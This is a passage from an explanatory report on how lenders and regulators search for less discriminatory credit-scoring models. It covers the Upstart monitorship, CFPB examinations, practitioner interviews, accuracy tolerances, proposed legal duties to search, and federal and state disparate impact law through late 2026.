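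Upstart's comparison better shows which model is more accurate, because it removes the variation between portions that affects both models. It does not show whether a difference of 5 points matters to the business, and neither does the monitor's range, because that range shrinks as a lender adds test data. With 15 portions, the monitor put the range at about 5 points, which Model 2 would only just fall within, though the monitor thought this was probably too narrow.

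The monitor also tested whether a small loss of accuracy persists over time. It trained a simplified baseline and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's. On loans from early 2019, it was 0.4 points worse, and the alternative beat the baseline on two of five portions of those loans. This supports the monitor's view that such differences may not last, but the evidence is limited because the monitor had used later data, including those 2019 loans, to decide which features to remove.

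Upstart argued that its business depends on giving banks and investors the most accurate predictions it can. It would have earned more in fees under either alternative, because more applicants would have accepted loans, but its funders would have borne any losses. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* explains that Upstart could struggle to raise money or sell its loans if it set its accuracy standard too low.

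The monitor replied that lenders will rarely, if ever, adopt a less discriminatory model if it must exactly match the baseline's measured performance. In the monitor's experience, alternatives commonly score somewhat lower because developers have optimised the baseline for that measure. Upstart itself usually forgoes accuracy gains of less than 1 point, because they would not justify the cost of updating its model.

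Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations, including testing for disparity before every update and searching for alternatives when a ratio falls below 90%. It also developed its own search method, which uses a second model to detect protected characteristics, as Zhao and Gordon did on the Adult dataset. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* reports significant gains in fairness with minimal loss of accuracy, but the monitor did not verify the method's results. Citing operating costs, Upstart planned to use its method to reduce disparate impact only when a ratio fell below 80%. It planned to keep a more traditional search for ratios between 80% and 90%.

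Black et al. present the monitorship as a successful partial search. The monitor found a model with significantly less disparity by changing only the features and hyperparameters. But that model was measurably less accurate by Upstart's standard, and Upstart did not adopt it.

### Searches by federal examiners

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has published a broader but much less detailed account of searches for alternatives to models in use. Its examiners reviewed credit card lenders' scoring models and found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. The examiners then used open-source software to search for alternative models that kept each lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm.

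The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that, for most of the models they reviewed, examiners found potential alternatives that appeared to reduce disparity meaningfully while predicting about as well. This is the best public evidence that Upstart is not an isolated case, and it comes from an agency with no product to sell. But the CFPB did not disclose how many models it reviewed, how large the reductions were or how much performance the alternatives lost. It also reported only on selected examinations, so the finding may not apply to lenders in general.

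The lenders had not searched adequately themselves. In separate examinations, the bureau found car lenders whose models sometimes used more than a thousand features. These lenders kept features that appeared to improve accuracy, without checking by how much, even when the features might also predict protected characteristics. A lender could therefore keep a feature that adds almost nothing to accuracy but substantially widens the disparity.

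Examiners told both groups of lenders to look for less discriminatory models. By January 2025 the credit card lenders had begun to develop search processes, but the CFPB did not report whether any of them had switched models. The *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024* says the bureau's priorities have since "shifted significantly".

### From dropping one feature to training thousands of models

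The interview study by Black and colleagues gives a better idea of how lenders normally search. The researchers contacted more than 100 people through their professional networks and referrals, and 35 from dozens of organisations took part in interviews of up to an hour. Of these, 11 worked mainly as engineers, 10 as outside specialists such as vendors, 7 as lawyers and 7 as regulators. The researchers grouped the answers into themes rather than counting how common each practice was.

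Most participants who discussed their methods described a "drop-one" search, in which the lender removes one feature, retrains the model, puts the feature back and tries the next. A lender with 100 features gets 100 alternatives but never tests the 4,950 models that leave out two features. If income and rent carry similar information, dropping either one may change little because the model can rely on the other. One engineer called drop-one an old method that no longer works.

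A few participants said their firms ran much larger searches, training thousands of models with different designs and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1–2% of the baseline's. The variety of designs probably matters more than the number of models. In the retraining experiments on public datasets, when the training procedure stayed the same, the expected gain from another model was tiny after about 60.

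Some lenders do not search for alternative models. One lawyer's firm often skips statistical tests of models that use ordinary credit data, partly because it is unsure what it would change. Another institution compares the default rate a model predicts for each group with that group's past rate. If the model does not widen the historical gap between groups, the institution considers the risk of discrimination low.

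That check can miss a large avoidable disparity. In the earlier population of 500 men and 500 women, a model that approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women would match the groups' history. But if that model made 100 errors, another model could in principle approve both groups at the same rate without making more errors.

The interviews show what some lenders do, but not how much disparity they remove. The researchers' questions for engineers included how often they had seen a less discriminatory model replace a baseline, but the paper reports no count. The researchers interviewed no one from smaller financial institutions or state regulators, and participants may have described their employers' work too favourably. The interviews also took place before the bureau's 2026 rule against disparate impact liability, so some lenders may have cut back their searches since then.

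### Who decides what counts as equal performance?

At many of the firms, the team responsible for fair lending only gives advice. Business executives decide whether to use a less discriminatory model and how much loss of performance to accept. Firms rarely have a fixed rule for this. One engineer said the staff responsible for a model's performance and those responsible for fair lending have to "hash it out".

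Some of the firms measure performance by accuracy, and others by estimating the money they would lose. Another common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, or KS, which is the largest gap at any cut-off between the share of good borrowers and the share of bad borrowers a model would approve. A model with a KS of 0.50 might approve 80% of good borrowers and 30% of bad ones, while one with a KS of 0.49 might approve 79% of good borrowers and the same share of bad ones. An outside specialist said that some modellers would reject the second model because its KS is below 0.50.

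Another specialist had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. A change of that size alters the ranking of one such pair in a million, a difference far too small to detect reliably with ordinary test data.

A former regulator said that several companies allowed no loss of performance and justified this by citing their interest in profit. One lawyer said, "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions." Even a small loss of performance can be expensive for a large lender. If a lender makes 100,000 loans a year and loses $5,000 on each default, a 0.1 percentage point increase in the default rate costs it $500,000 a year.

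But a tolerance of zero can also rule out models that score slightly lower than the baseline yet would perform equally well on new applicants, since the baseline's lead may be partly luck.

Two of the outside specialists complained that lenders accept larger losses in model performance elsewhere. Performance tends to fall as the economy and the applicants change, which modellers call drift. One specialist gave the example of a lender that lets performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining the model. The two specialists asked why a loss that does not matter to the lender's financial safety should matter when it reduces disparity.

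Relman Colfax's reports show that some lenders have accepted this argument. Relman Colfax explains that if a lender allows a model's KS to be 5% lower on later data than during development, it might apply the same limit to alternatives. With a baseline KS of 0.50, an alternative would need a KS of at least 0.475.

The complaint is convincing against a lender that calls every loss of accuracy unacceptable, but it is less useful for deciding how much loss to accept. A lender keeps a drifting model partly to avoid the cost of rebuilding it, but it saves no such cost by choosing the less accurate of two finished models. The less accurate model may also drift after deployment, which would add to its initial loss. A lender could better decide how much loss to accept by estimating how much money each loss would cost it.

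### When builders cannot see the results

Having different people build models and test them for disparity may have worked for small, simple models, but participants said it seriously hinders work on larger ones. One engineer wanted builders to consider fairness from the start, and said resistance to this was part of the reason they left the company.

Some lenders have begun to relax the separation between the teams that build models and those that test them for disparity. In one arrangement, a single team develops the best-performing model and then tests it for disparity. This saves the time needed to explain the model to a second team. However, because the team starts testing only after the model is finished, it may still overlook fairer designs it could have chosen earlier.

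One institution's cap on disparity checks helps prevent model builders from using the checks to infer applicants' race. Suppose a builder changes a model so that it approves more people from one district, and the measured gap between Black and white applicants narrows. The builder can infer that many of the newly approved applicants are Black. By repeating this for other districts, the builder could roughly estimate how applicants' race varies by district without seeing any individual records.

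Other lenders have been less cautious. An engineer at one firm described an automated search that repeatedly used disparity results to choose which features and hyperparameters to try next. The firm's lawyers approved the search because it used demographic data only to score models after training. A cap on test runs therefore reflects one institution's view of its legal risk rather than a limit that every lender faces.

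## How much searching can the law require?

Lenders largely decide for themselves how hard to look for a less discriminatory model, and some do not look at all. In a 2024 article, Black and colleagues argue that the law should require lenders, employers and housing providers to make a reasonable search before they deploy a model with a disparate impact, and to use a suitable alternative if they find one. No court had considered such a duty when the article was written.

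Two proposals would create a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models. Courts could make the search part of the business necessity defence, so that a lender would have to show that it had looked for alternatives as well as that its model predicts default. Regulators could also require a search as part of building any model, so that the duty would not depend on a rejected applicant suing.

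Under the usual three-step test, the applicant has to produce the less discriminatory alternative. Few applicants have the lender's data, or the money and computing power to train rival models, while developers already compare many models for accuracy. Black and colleagues argue that if the search is left to applicants, the outcome depends mostly on how well funded they are.

The proposal has some support in older employment law. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court required an employer to show that no acceptable alternative with less racial impact existed. Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Supreme Court said that once an employer had justified its test, workers could show that such an alternative existed. That order became standard, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, in 1991.

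Black and colleagues respond that *Albemarle* gave workers an extra way to win without relieving employers of the earlier burden. They also cite 1978 guidelines from four federal agencies that called on employers to make a reasonable search for alternatives when validating a hiring test. Their reading is plausible, but courts have followed the *Albemarle* order of proof for decades, and a judge would have to depart from it to impose a duty to search on employers.

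### A search with no natural end

However many models a company trains, an opponent can always point to one it did not try. A court looking back may also know which change would have worked, but the developer had thousands of possible changes to choose from. Companies could reasonably object to a duty if they learn how much searching it requires only after someone sues them.

Black and colleagues would require companies to make a reasonable effort to find a less discriminatory model, but not to find the least discriminatory one. How much effort is reasonable would depend on the company's resources and the severity of the disparity, so a national bank with a 15-point disparity would have to do more than a small credit union with a 3-point one.

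The stopping rule of Hays and colleagues scales in much the same way. In the earlier example, the rule ends the search after 985 models if the lowest disparity found stays at 10 points, but after about 160 if it stays at 2 points. The search also ends after about 160 models if the disparity stays at 10 points but each model costs $500 instead of $100, as it might for a lender with fewer resources.

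If developers choose how much a one-point reduction is worth, they can justify stopping the search at almost any point. Regulators could make the duty more predictable by setting a minimum value, but they would have to defend that figure as a policy judgement. A stopping certificate also covers only one training procedure. Whether the developer should have tried new data or another prediction target would still be a matter of judgement, and a court would need a record of what the developer considered and why.

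The duty could also be unfair to a company that had little to gain from searching. If the business necessity defence requires a search, a lender that never searched could lose even if no meaningful alternative existed. A court could let that lender rely on the error budget instead. For example, in the population of 1,000 applicants, no alternative to the baseline with 10 errors could remove more than 4 of its 22 points of disparity. Few models are accurate enough for this argument to succeed.

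### Blame for a model the developer could not identify

A plaintiff who sues after a model has been in use has records that the company didn't have when it chose the model. The plaintiff can use those records to pick an alternative model that looks fairer partly by luck.

Laufer and colleagues point out that plaintiffs and courts can use an LDA to prove that a company needlessly discriminated in the past, or to replace the company's model from now on. They note that earlier work had not made clear whether these purposes call for different definitions of an LDA.

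Suppose the earlier lender, whose two models looked identical on all its data, made a reasonable search in January 2025 and chose model A. A year later, new applicants' records favour model B.

| Question | Information a court should use | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lender discriminate by choosing A? | What the lender knew, or could have learned with reasonable effort, in January 2025 | No |
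| Should the lender switch to B? | Everything known now, including the new applicants | Yes, if B's projected accuracy is still as good |

If the lender had never measured disparity, or had trained only A, it would not have known about B in January 2025. But it could have learned about B with ordinary effort, so a duty to search would stop it from using its ignorance as a defence. Nobody could have had the new applicants' records at that point, so those records should not count against the lender's original choice.

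Some of Title VII's wording suits the forward-looking use. A worker can win by showing an alternative practice that the employer "refuses to adopt". On one reading, an employer becomes liable only if it rejects an alternative it knows about. This protects employers from blame for models they could not have identified, but it also gives them a reason not to look. According to Laufer and colleagues, another purpose of LDAs is to encourage companies to search before anyone sues. Companies would have little reason to do so if a court could only order them to switch models.

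Separating the two questions answers most of the objection, but it does not help a company that searched reasonably and still missed a model that a better-funded plaintiff later found using the same data. That company could still lose under the existing three-step test, and the duty Black and colleagues propose would not necessarily protect it.

### How much may an alternative cost?

Even small losses of performance cost money, as they did for the lender in the earlier example, which lost $500,000 a year to extra defaults. Such a lender may not have intended to discriminate, and competitors that nobody has sued would not bear the same cost.

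Black and colleagues' definition of an LDA largely avoids the problem by requiring equal performance within a tolerance. But someone has to set the tolerance, and legal authorities have disagreed about how good an alternative must be.

| Authority | What the alternative must do |
|---|---|
| *Robinson v. Lorillard*, 1971 | Serve the business purpose better, or equally well with less racial impact |
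| *Albemarle*, 1975 | Serve the employer's legitimate interest without a similar racial effect |
| Federal hiring guidelines, 1978 | Be "substantially equally valid" |
| *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, 1989 | Be equally effective, taking cost and other burdens into account |
| Housing department rule, 2013, restored in 2023 | Serve the defendant's legitimate interests with a less discriminatory effect |
| Housing department rule, 2020 | Be equally effective, without materially greater costs or other material burdens |

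*Wards Cove* made disparate impact cases much harder for workers to win. Congress responded in 1991 by restoring the law on alternative practices as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the decision, but did not say what that law was. Cost probably still matters in employment cases, because four justices had already written in 1988 that it helps determine whether an alternative is equally effective. Black and colleagues conclude that an alternative need not match the original practice exactly and may cost the defendant somewhat more, but acknowledge that the cases are inconsistent.

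The clearest contrast is between the 2020 and 2023 rules of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Suppose a mortgage lender could halve its disparity by using a model that would cost it $500,000 more a year in defaults. Under the 2020 rule, the lender could argue that the alternative is less effective because it predicts default less well, or that the extra cost is material. The cost argument would be stronger for a small lender than for a bank that earns billions. Under the 2023 rule, the plaintiff would have to show only that the alternative still serves the lender's interest in limiting defaults. The lender could cite the $500,000 loss as evidence that it does not, but the loss would not automatically decide the case.

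The 2020 rule never took effect. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked it shortly before its effective date, and HUD reinstated the 2013 rule in 2023 (HUD, 2026).

Requiring alternatives to be exactly as accurate as the baseline would exclude most real ones. Upstart's monitor found that alternatives commonly score slightly below the baseline, and part of that difference may be chance. Cost is a much stronger objection to requiring a company to use an expensive alternative than to requiring it to search for one. If a company searches and finds only costly alternatives, it can show a court what each would cost, which it could only guess without searching.

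### Federal law in December 2026

Federal agencies have moved away from disparate impact altogether. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump issued on 23 April 2025, makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directs agencies to consider repealing regulations that impose such liability. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or stop private plaintiffs from suing under one.

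The CFPB's final rule of 22 April 2026, in force since 21 July, removes the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and adds a statement that the test does not apply under the act. A lender that uses a neutral-looking criterion now breaks the law only if it designed or applied the criterion as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. A lender whose model unintentionally produces a large disparity no longer violates the regulation, even if an equally accurate model would produce a smaller one.

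The CFPB reasons that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no language about the effects of a lender's actions, unlike the Fair Housing Act, which forbids making housing "otherwise unavailable" because of race. Opponents of this reading cite a 1976 report in which a Senate committee told courts and agencies they were free to consider effects. The bureau gives the statute's text more weight than the report.

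Courts ultimately decide what the act means, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the act allows disparate impact claims, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding the question. A borrower can therefore still bring a claim, but NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* warns that the court would have to reject the bureau's interpretation for the claim to succeed.

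The challenge in the District of Columbia will not settle the question soon. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. It expects an appeal whoever wins and says the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau. The plaintiffs include the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and SolasAI, which sells software for finding less discriminatory models. Their lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart.

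The rule also leaves lenders unsure about voluntary searches. Some commenters asked the bureau to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race and other characteristics to test their own practices. The bureau declined to add such a statement, partly because it considered the necessary guidance too detailed for a regulation. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau told Congress in spring 2026, before the rule took effect, that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement.

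On 14 January 2026, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its disparate impact rule and leaving the matter to the courts. In a later supplemental notice, HUD still described this as a proposal, and proposed removing similar provisions that apply to organisations receiving its funding. HUD has also revoked guidance it considered inconsistent with the Fair Housing Act, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

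If the rule were deleted, people could still bring claims against mortgage lenders and landlords, because the Fair Housing Act itself allows them. But the department's wording on alternatives would be gone, so judges would have to decide from case law how much extra cost a defendant must accept.

**Employment.** Disparate impact is written into Title VII, so only Congress can remove it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can still choose which cases to pursue, and in September 2025 it told staff to close pending charges based solely on disparate impact. Workers can sue on their own, but without the agency's help in obtaining the employer's data, which they would need to look for an LDA.

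### State law

State law now matters more, especially for credit cards, car loans and other lending outside housing. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules that cover lending, housing and employment. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

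On 17 September 2026, 14 state attorneys general confirmed in guidance that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment, as NFHA (2026) reported. A lender that uses one model nationwide may therefore have good reason to keep searching even if the CFPB's rule survives. One anonymous commenter on that rule expected little change in how banks organise their fair lending work, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate impact claims.
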